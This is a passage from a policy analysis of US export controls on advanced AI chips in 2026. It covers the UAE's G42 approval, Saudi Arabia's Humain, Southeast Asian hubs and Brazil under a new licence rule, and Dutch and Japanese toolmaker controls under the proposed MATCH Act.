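| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence needed, which BIS intends to "favorably review" | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | Licence needed unless BIS approves the company | Not applicable |

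The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Mondaq notes that the purchaser and any intermediary need not be listed. A broker can still place the order, but the seller can check the end user by asking one of a few well-known organisations, which is much easier than investigating an unknown company with a rented warehouse.

A company that wants to join the list must ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no part in the decision. According to the National Law Review, BIS had not explained what an application should contain, beyond pointing to a general provision that was not written for this purpose.

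In July critics worried that G42 would rent its new computing power to Beijing (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). The requirement that every end user be approved probably did not prevent such rentals, because BIS had long held that a cloud customer receives no goods. But approval under the July rule does not override controls on particular uses and users. The November rule on remote access is one such control, so G42 now needs a licence to rent a Chinese company computing power equivalent to more than 750 H100s.

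### Will G42 become American?

BIS gave G42 and Core42 270 days, until 6 April 2027, to become "U.S. companies". If they miss the deadline, they must apply for an advisory opinion to keep their approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export lawyers said they had never seen such a condition. BIS did not define "U.S. company", so G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. It could also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board.

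The condition about becoming American appears in the rule's introduction but not in its legal text, which ends the approval on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under a literal reading, G42 could reincorporate in Delaware and still lose its approval if BIS did nothing.

Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. June Park, a political economist affiliated with Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring G42. She thinks the ambiguity will last as long as Washington sees commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

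G42 could lose customers if it were sold to American owners. It offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under their own legal and political control. But an American company has to hand over data to American investigators who have a warrant, wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch.

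Washington may want equity in G42, since the administration has already taken a stake in Intel. Or it may want a set date for reopening negotiations, or a way out of the deal if chips start reaching China. Officials may have more than one of these motives, and may not have decided among them.

### How the terms bind each side

Because G42's chip access has an expiry date, Washington can end it by doing nothing, just as it can let the suspension of the Affiliates Rule lapse. The date gives G42 a strong reason to keep its promises until April, but it also makes future supply less certain, which weakens G42's reason to keep them afterwards.

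A deadline also encourages a buyer to stock up. The July rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 can buy before April, so the practical limits are power and Nvidia's delivery schedule. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 86,000 B300s, and if G42 can get them in time, losing its approval will mostly threaten later phases.

Listing recipients by name lets Washington punish one company without downgrading a whole country. A threat to do so is easier to carry out, and so more believable, than a threat to cut off the UAE. But it is also a smaller threat, because if G42 lost its approval, Microsoft, OpenAI and Emirati government agencies could still bring chips to Abu Dhabi, and G42 itself could still apply for licences.

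The eight American companies on the list also make it harder for the US government to reverse its policy. Each can build in the UAE indefinitely and will lobby against any move that leaves its buildings without chips. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake have similar reasons to lobby for G42 because they own shares in it.

Investment in the United States gives both Washington and the UAE leverage. Washington could freeze money the UAE has already put into American projects, and Abu Dhabi could not easily withdraw it. Core42, for example, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. The UAE's leverage comes from money it has not yet invested, because American AI companies want it. MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 and has also backed OpenAI and xAI. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands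 Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in OpenAI's next round, of $20 billion to $30 billion.

The $1.4 trillion pledge is a weaker commitment, because Abu Dhabi can slow down over the many years it would take to carry out without openly breaking its word. The promise to match investment in AI infrastructure is narrower and, in principle, easier to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE reaffirmed that promise in July.

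### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia started level with the UAE but fell behind. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, backs Humain, which launched in May 2025. Humain and Nvidia announced up to 500 MW of data centres over five years, enough for several hundred thousand chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Saudi Arabia signed its AI agreement with the US in November 2025, six months after the UAE. The July 2026 rule does not mention Saudi Arabia.

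Humain still buys chips under licences, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. Park thinks such a licence "may be ephemeral". She attributes the difference between Saudi Arabia and the UAE partly to defence ties. The UAE and India are the only US Major Defense Partners, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and it is unclear whether anyone similar monitors Humain's compliance. Links to China explain less of the difference, because Congress has questioned both Saudi Arabia and the UAE about theirs.

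By September 2026 Humain was nonetheless running a cloud service on Nvidia B300s and another system on AMD chips. In October it expanded its Nvidia plans to as much as 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The first 6,000 are B300s due by the end of 2026. The other 21,000 are from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and should start arriving in mid-2027.

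An order for 27,000 chips looks smaller than the 35,000 that Washington approved, but that approval was in GB300-equivalents. If a Rubin chip is more than about 1.4 times as fast as a GB300, which is likely for a new generation, the whole order exceeds the limit:

$$6{,}000 + 1.4 \times 21{,}000 \approx 35{,}400$$

Humain has set aside 50 MW of its 70 MW order of Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer, which might have its own licence. If it does, the rest of the order would probably fit within Humain's existing approval. If not, Humain will need US permission again in 2027, a few months after G42's approval expires.

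Humain plans far more data-centre capacity than its chip supply can fill. It wants 1.7 GW in 2027, and 84 MW is about 5% of that. Tenants may bring some of the remaining chips, but they would probably need American licences too. The first large foreign tenant, the cloud company Nebius, has signed only a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, starting in late 2027.

In the autumn of 2026, G42 was discussing a sale to Americans, while Humain took on another Saudi owner. The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, acquired 49% of Humain on 1 November, and the Public Investment Fund kept 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. If a standing approval turns out to require American ownership, Saudi Arabia is now further from meeting that requirement.

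### The war with Iran

The UAE first lobbied Washington against going to war with Iran, but it joined the American campaign after Iranian drones hit the country in 2026. Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials then asked the White House to upgrade the country's export status, pointing out that India's trade benefits had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner. BIS openly gave the UAE's help in the campaign as a reason for the July rule, and governments rarely confirm issue linkage so clearly.

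The war made the UAE more valuable to Washington, which also wants to keep its military bases there. Punishing G42 over a minor breach would now risk the wider relationship with the UAE, so the threat to cut the company off from chips has become less credible. This effect may not last, because Washington has already rewarded the airstrikes and in the next negotiation will care more about the help it still needs.

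The fighting also made the data centres less secure. In March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In September Amazon said it could not restore data held in only one of its UAE zones. The same month Reuters reported that the UAE was reworking the 5 GW campus into a network of smaller sites, with air defences and some facilities underground. Each site needs its own grid connection, and a large training run works best when its chips are close together.

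An executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped" and that the first 200 MW was almost complete (*¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*).

These attacks strengthen Washington's position in one respect, because an operator that loses chips has to go back to the same supplier for more. They also encourage American companies to keep spare capacity elsewhere, which makes the companies less dependent on Abu Dhabi. But the attacks create a new problem for inspectors, since an operator could secretly sell chips and report that a strike had destroyed them.

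### What changes once the data centres are running

Vernon's theory predicts that the UAE's bargaining position will improve as the data centers fill with chips. How much it improves depends on what the US can still withhold.

Washington can stop sales of new chips, and G42's chips would fall further behind the best available each year. It can also press American companies to end repairs and software updates. Much of the software on these systems comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, and losing it would hurt G42 sooner than losing the next generation of chips. G42 could not buy from AMD or Qualcomm instead, because their chips need American approval too.

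The US government could not take back the chips it had already let G42 buy, the weights of models trained on them, or the power stations and engineering experience the UAE had gained.

Who owns and operates the chips therefore matters as much as where they are. Washington can order Microsoft to switch off a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft would have to obey or face prosecution at home. It has no such power over G42. This may be the best security argument for making G42 an American company, because Washington could then order it to switch off its existing chips. The Emirati government would still control the land, electricity and police, and could block the order.

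The UAE could hurt the United States faster than Washington could hurt the UAE, much as China can with magnets. If OpenAI served customers from Abu Dhabi, switching off the power would hurt it within minutes, while a halt in chip sales would take years to hurt the UAE badly. However, the UAE could cut the power only once, because no American company would build there again. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, notes that large cloud companies can move work to other data centres fairly easily. That also weakens the threat, as long as they have spare capacity elsewhere.

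So far the evidence does not support Vernon's prediction. The UAE won much better terms in July 2026, when its first chips had only just arrived and Stargate had not opened. Saudi Arabia had chips in service by September but still relied on licences. War and defence ties explain the terms better than completed buildings do. The renewal in April 2027 should be a fairer test, because by then G42 will probably be running tens of thousands of American chips.

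### Do the deals serve American interests?

Supporters think the deals keep the Gulf from turning to Chinese technology. Otaiba has said the UAE is "all-in on American tech" and is not hedging. G42's break with Huawei supports him, but Chinese competition in the most advanced chips is not very strong yet. At IFP's estimated 2026 production rate, Huawei would need roughly three to seven years to fill Stargate's first phase. This suggests Washington could have asked for more. The supporters' argument is stronger for cloud services, which Huawei has sold in Saudi Arabia since 2023. The American approvals for Humain have not ended those sales.

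The deals could also add to the computing power that American companies can use. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting for connections to the American grid. The UAE can build faster because state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. It is pairing 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027. If electricity is the bottleneck, chips in Abu Dhabi can do work that would otherwise have to wait. But if chips themselves are scarce, sending them to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for American data centres.

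Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf is making itself part of America's computing network, to serve regions that American data centres cannot reach well. He also sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and American cloud companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the agreement was one of the administration's most significant achievements.

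Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that fighting alongside the United States does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure. The UAE's record supports his objection, since American goods long reached Iran through the UAE while it was an American ally. War has presumably made the Emirati government much less tolerant of trade with Iran, but it gives the government no such reason to police sales to China. G42 has cut its Chinese ties, but Emirati state funds such as Mubadala still invest in China.

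Other critics oppose building so much computing power outside the United States, where American courts and inspectors have less authority. G42's offer of "sovereign AI" gives them a good argument, because its customers are paying to be less exposed to American law. Approving only American operators would address much of this objection, but the UAE would then get far less of what it wanted from the deal.

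The sharpest dispute is over an investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Kessler said he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or the company's executives.

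No public evidence shows that the payment changed a decision about chips. The war is enough to explain the July rule, but it cannot explain the May 2025 framework, which came four months after the payment but also after about two years of Emirati lobbying. Even if the payment had no effect, a future administration could cite it as a reason to reopen the deal, however well G42 protects its chips.

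## How Southeast Asian hubs and Brazil respond

Since November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. None of the five has an approval like the one Washington gave the UAE's government and G42, and none has openly defied the new rule. Within days of the rule's release, their governments promised to cooperate, or at least to study it. By the end of the month they had enforced much less than they had promised, partly because some lack the laws to do it.

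### What a hub earns from each side

A hub earns money from American companies, which open offices and data centres there, and from Chinese companies, which rent computing power from its operators and buy from its traders. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that governments in the region have tried to stay neutral and welcome data-centre investment from both the United States and China.

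Singapore mostly handles billing for chips used elsewhere. Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of its worldwide chip revenue, but companies use only 1% of the chips there, according to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. If both percentages are shares of Nvidia's worldwide sales, about 95% of what it bills to Singapore ends up somewhere else. This alone isn't evidence of smuggling, because a company can order through its Singapore office and have the chips delivered straight to a data centre in another country. But Singapore's customs officers can't inspect chips delivered that way.

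Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). That total probably includes money that investors have promised but not yet spent, because the UN's trade agency counted only $4 billion in Malaysia in the first three quarters of 2025, and $9 billion in Thailand. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 have started operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Many of the other 62 presumably still need chips, which gives Washington leverage over Malaysia that it would not have if they were all finished.

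The new licence requirement can deter a third-country government more than the threat of a complete cut-off does, because the government is more likely to believe in a smaller punishment. Suppose again that tolerating the trade is worth $300 million a year and a complete cut-off would cost $3 billion. If the government puts the chance of a cut-off at 5%, its expected loss is only $150 million and it has no reason to act. Now suppose that Washington can also slow down licences, which would cost the country $500 million a year, and that the government thinks this is 70% likely. The expected loss from slower licences is $350 million, so the government does better by enforcing the controls.

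The exemption for American companies weakens this threat, because a hub that annoys Washington would still get new American-owned data centres. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that firms that want to own their chips, such as telecoms companies and research institutes, lose out. He expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Lenders also want to know when the chips will arrive, and he said some Malaysian deals were on hold even before the rule came out.

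### Singapore

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to evade those controls or that break its own laws. In practice, its police look for deception. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud in the 2025 case over $390 million of servers, and since February 2025 the police have been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations.

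This approach depends on evidence from the seller, because to prove that a buyer deceived a server maker, prosecutors have to show what the buyer said and that it misled the server maker. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country asked Supermicro for help and got very little, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

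Teo said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. One possible reason here is that American prosecutors were building a case against Supermicro insiders, whom they charged in March 2026. The American case also shows a limit of fraud law, because the buyer may not have deceived the seller if the seller's own staff took part in the scheme, as the indictment alleges.

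The Megaspeed investigation is known to have led to sanctions against one person, a former executive. Police found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information, and the authorities issued her a stern warning and barred her from re-entering the country.

Singapore has been more useful to Washington as a host for inspectors. BIS officers need local consent to inspect a Singaporean warehouse, and in June 2025 Singapore helped them check Megaspeed's goods and documents on site. Wong has offered to help with more checks. He also said of the chips in Singapore's data centres that the government knows "exactly how they are deployed". That is believable for a small number of chips in a small country, but tracking chips inside Singapore wouldn't have found the ones missing from Megaspeed's sites, which came in through Malaysian and Indonesian customs.

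In return, Singapore wants easier access to chips. Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). This could mean faster licences for companies that Singapore has vetted, or a list of approved recipients like the UAE's. Two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they are exploring such access for "Singapore companies", according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

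Singapore's bargaining position is weaker than it looks. Teo pointed out that about 6,000 American companies operate there, and they would be natural allies in a dispute with Washington. But those building data centres already get chips without a licence, so they have little reason to lobby for their local competitors.

### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin, tranship them or carry them through the country. The rule builds on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods with military uses. A trader who moves Nvidia chips from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit therefore breaks both Malaysian and American law.

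In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia also promised the United States that it would align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them, and the United States limited its tariffs on Malaysian goods. Those clauses may have little force now, because the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026 and Malaysia lost much of what it had gained from the deal. When the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, listed Malaysia's existing controls in November, he cited the Strategic Trade Act and the 2025 requirements, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Those controls don't depend on the trade agreement, so they should survive if it collapses.

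On 12 November, four days before the American rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia would require data centres by law to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. He said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them, and that the Digital Ministry was checking whether existing laws applied. The check is odd because the permit rule should cover any such re-exports after July 2025. Perhaps the re-exports were older, or the authorities have never tested the rule in court.

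Disclosure would help most if officials could compare the number of chips a company imported with the numbers it exported with a permit and has at its sites. A company that imported 10,000, exported none and can show only 6,000 would have to explain the other 4,000. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites. Electricity use is a poor substitute for these counts. At 2.3 kilowatts each, 10,000 busy B300s draw 23 megawatts, but so would a larger number of partly idle or older chips. Malaysia also plans to bill operators for power they reserve and don't use, which would at least make it more expensive to keep an empty data centre as cover.

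The duty narrowed within two weeks, when Johari said on 24 November that it would apply only to chips subject to American export controls. He also said his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. In colocation, where the operator supplies the building and power and the tenant brings the chips, the operator may not know who is using them.

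Gobind's ministry expects to bring the data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies need American licences by 17 February 2027, so the deadline will probably pass before Malaysia can require any of them to disclose their customers.

On 18 November, Johari told operators to comply with the American rule. A week later he said it was already in force, although his ministry hadn't issued an official notice because it was still asking Washington to clarify the terms. After BIS put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, the government also began preparing an advisory about blacklisted firms (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

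His position on Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, moved further. On 12 November the government had no plans to investigate it. By 24 November agencies were verifying its activities, and Johari was referring questions about a police investigation to the home minister. The American rule and the Entity List designation both came between those dates. Malaysian officials may have learned more in that time, but the timing fits a government that reacts when the threat from Washington becomes more credible. Johari also said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that tenants had broken American rules, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a compilation of news reports. This is consistent with what he said on 12 November, since some re-exports are legal.

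### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand's vice commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that her country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a hub for sending American chips to China, and would look more closely at data centres. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports her remarks and Indonesia's more cautious reply that it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment.

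Thailand and Indonesia lack the legal tools that Singapore and Malaysia have. According to Wihardja, Thailand has not fully implemented its export-control framework, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and sector laws. She says an importer there can re-export goods "without clear legal consequences". A Thai or Indonesian official could know that servers were leaving for China and still have trouble finding an offence to charge.

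Indonesia has still helped an American investigation. Earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request, officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks with no chips, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. The raid came too late to stop a shipment, and Indonesia would still need a new law to punish future ones.

### Brazil

Brazilians were more surprised to see their country on the list than Singaporeans were to see theirs, since most reported smuggling cases run through Asia. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the US government cited the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and Huawei's cloud business there, but did not accuse the country of deliberately diverting chips.

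Most of what Brazil has at stake is still planned. Between January 2025 and October 2026, developers of 159 data-centre projects asked Brazil's grid operator for 20.7 GW of connections, and it approved 123 of them, needing 14.2 GW, according to JC's *Desejando direcionar até 10% do consumo de energia para data centers projetados* (2026). The government is preparing tax incentives for data centres under a scheme called Redata. The licence requirement could also affect a supercomputer that the government plans to buy, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026).

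The day after the announcement, Brazilian officials said the government might contest the rule or negotiate, but had not decided and was not very worried, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. They thought American control over the supply of chips gave Washington great influence over who gets them, which may be why they saw little point in protesting loudly. The government then set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule requires authorisation and is not a ban.

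The strongest complaint came from ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies. It said the rule could create unequal competition, because the American companies behind the main cloud services don't need licences and their Brazilian competitors do. ABES wants the Brazilian government to negotiate and offer cooperation on export controls. This is probably the most useful thing Brazil could offer, because BIS says it considers such cooperation when it reviews licences.

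Brazil has a bigger dispute with Washington over tariffs, though. Since July 2026 the United States has charged a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods, with a further 12.5% on some of them. Talks have been stuck since September, according to Exame's *Governo Lula cobra dos EUA documento para destravar negociações sobre tarifaço* (2026), and Brazil wanted to restart them before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Márcio Elias Rosa, one of the ministers leading the chip task force, also handles the tariff talks. He could easily put chips on the same agenda, but Washington could then ask for concessions on tariffs or Brazil's digital regulation in exchange for licences. In Drezner's terms, a government that expects many more disputes with the United States has good reason not to concede easily on this one.

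A large data-centre complex under construction at Pecém, in north-eastern Brazil, has ties to ByteDance. An operator there would need a licence to supply ByteDance with computing power above the American threshold, unless the exception for recommender systems applied.

### Pressure from Beijing

A company that obeys American export rules may face legal trouble in China. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break those rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone carrying out the restrictions could be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. That law forbids organisations from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets the companies harmed sue in Chinese courts.

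The same law could in principle apply to rented chips. Suppose an operator in Johor ends a Chinese company's lease in February because it can't get an American licence, and the tenant sues in Shenzhen for the cost of moving its work elsewhere. A judgement would be hard to collect unless the operator has offices, customers or bank accounts in China. The threat therefore works best against large companies that do business in both countries, which also have the most to lose if Washington cuts off their chip supply.

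Okun and Viterale, who work for a consultancy in Singapore, list earlier cases in which Beijing punished companies because their governments had offended it. It punished South Korean companies over an American missile system, Australian companies over their government's questions about the origins of COVID-19, and Japanese companies over their prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. They cite no case of a Southeast Asian data-centre company that suffered for obeying American chip rules.

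Those precedents probably overstate the risk for the hubs. South Korea, Australia and Japan had each done something that Beijing objected to, while the hubs are reacting to a rule that Washington wrote. China's commerce ministry aimed its November threat at the United States, which it accused of arbitrarily interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Jornal do Comércio's *China ameaça retaliar se EUA restringirem acesso remoto a chips de IA* (2026). Punishing Malaysia would also hurt Chinese companies that rent computing power there. But a hub that passed its own law against Chinese tenants would be much more exposed to retaliation. Its government therefore has a reason to tell operators to follow the American rule and let them turn away the tenants themselves, which is roughly what Malaysia has done.

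### What each response does to the controls

The distance between statements and enforcement is widest in the countries with the weakest laws:

| Country | Officials' position in November 2026 | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Will facilitate American checks and act against circumvention | Fraud charges in 2025, a site check with BIS, a warning to a former Megaspeed executive |
| Malaysia | Operators should comply, and a law will require disclosure | A permit rule with no prosecution that ministers have mentioned, customs checks, an investigation of Speedmatrix |
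| Thailand | Does not want to be a transhipment hub | A framework it has not fully implemented |
| Indonesia | Is reviewing the rule | A raid at the FBI's request |
| Brazil | The rule is not a ban | No known case |

Compliance raises exclusion the most. With the low rental estimate of 670,000 H100-equivalents and assumed demand of 3 million, exclusion came to about 56%. Ending half of those leases would raise it to 67%, or to about 64% if a quarter of the lost computing power came back as smuggled chips. Greg Poling, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the American message as a choice between the best American chips and Chinese customers. An operator that plans to keep buying chips will usually give up the customers, but one that has finished buying may keep them.

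Partial enforcement leaves the American rule in force while chips continue to leak, and it can last for years because it suits the hub. A government can announce a disclosure law, take a year to pass it, and meanwhile point to the announcement whenever Washington complains. But partial enforcement isn't always a sign of bad faith. Singapore had trouble getting evidence from an American company, and Malaysia had never required the records it now needs.

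An exemption would reduce the control's legal reach, but it could still help keep chips from the countries the control targets if the hub offered something useful in return. Singapore's offer of inspections is more useful to BIS than assurances in a licence application, because inspections let officers count the chips. Malaysia and Thailand may then ask for the same terms with weaker checks, and each exemption makes the next one harder to refuse.

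Turning to Chinese suppliers would do more damage in the long run, because a country that can replace American chips loses less if Washington cuts it off. Huawei already sells cloud services in Brazil, and many Southeast Asian data centres use both American and Chinese technology. But Huawei has few chips to sell. Just a tenth of the capacity that Brazil's grid operator has approved could power about 600,000 B300s, nearly four times the top of IFP's estimate for Huawei's entire output in 2026. For now, every Ascend that Huawei sends to Brazil or Malaysia is one that a company in China can't use unless it rents it back.

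Smugglers can also move to a country where sellers don't need a licence. C4ADS found restricted chips passing through both Vietnam and India. Vietnam is in Country Group D:1, and the November rule restored an older licence requirement for that group, according to Morrison Foerster, but neither requirement covers India. The rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Adding a country this way is quicker than writing a new rule, but officials first have to notice that the trade has moved. In the Megaspeed case, more than two years passed between the company's first large imports and the Entity List designation.

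## How allied and middle-ranked countries respond

A few American allies make chipmaking tools, processors and memory, so their companies could undo the controls by selling directly to China, whereas traders in Southeast Asia can only resell chips made by others. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make chipmaking tools, TSMC in Taiwan makes processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other friendly countries, such as Poland and India, mainly want to buy chips and have complained about where they rank for access.

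### The Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese factories make advanced chips with ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, but industry insiders estimate only about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%.

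In October 2022 the United States restricted American toolmakers' sales to China and lobbied the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers. Both agreed in principle by the end of the year, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's best DUV machines.

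China could still buy many chipmaking machines under these controls. Its share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Both governments also let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese factories, even models they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in those factories.

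By going along with Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments kept control of their own licensing, so they can also decide how strictly to apply the rules. When BIS extended its reach over foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch widened their controls again from April 2025, partly so that ASML would apply to The Hague for licences rather than to Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

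American law could reach Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' sales through the foreign direct product rule, and these companies also need American parts. But cutting ASML off from those parts would be a poor threat, because TSMC and the American chipmakers depend on its machines. Washington's realistic option is to make particular sales to China illegal and punish the company if it makes them.

### What the MATCH Act would compel

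Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls, and the Commerce Department would then apply American law to their companies' sales. Zhang (2026) notes in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the deadline could be extended by up to 90 days. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, allies would have until the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the full extension.

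The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type of DUV machine, to anywhere in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It also names five Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, whose factories would face a presumption of denial for other equipment. ChinaTalk points out that no president could drop these controls alone, because they would be law.

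Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The negotiators had also softened the part about servicing. The Senate's text called for a policy of denying servicing licences, but under the revised version the companies would need American permission and might get it.

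That change matters because losing maintenance would hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner than a ban on new machines. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new ones would have little effect on them before about 2030. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories' yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Under the softer text, BIS controls maintenance licence by licence, and Beijing can bargain over those licences as it did over the H20.

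The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that another country would not dictate Dutch policy, according to IBC World News' *Netherlands opposes US chip export control bill*. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Dutch were focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". The government prefers to judge licences case by case.

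China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion of €32.7 billion, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%. He also argued that the bill would speed up Chinese competitors. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, while ASML was still selling heavily there. Continued sales have therefore not stopped Chinese factories from switching to domestic tools, although they would surely buy more of them if they could no longer buy from ASML.

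Japan has at least as much to lose commercially as the Netherlands, since Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. But Beijing has already punished Japanese companies over Taiwan, so the Japanese government has less goodwill there to protect.

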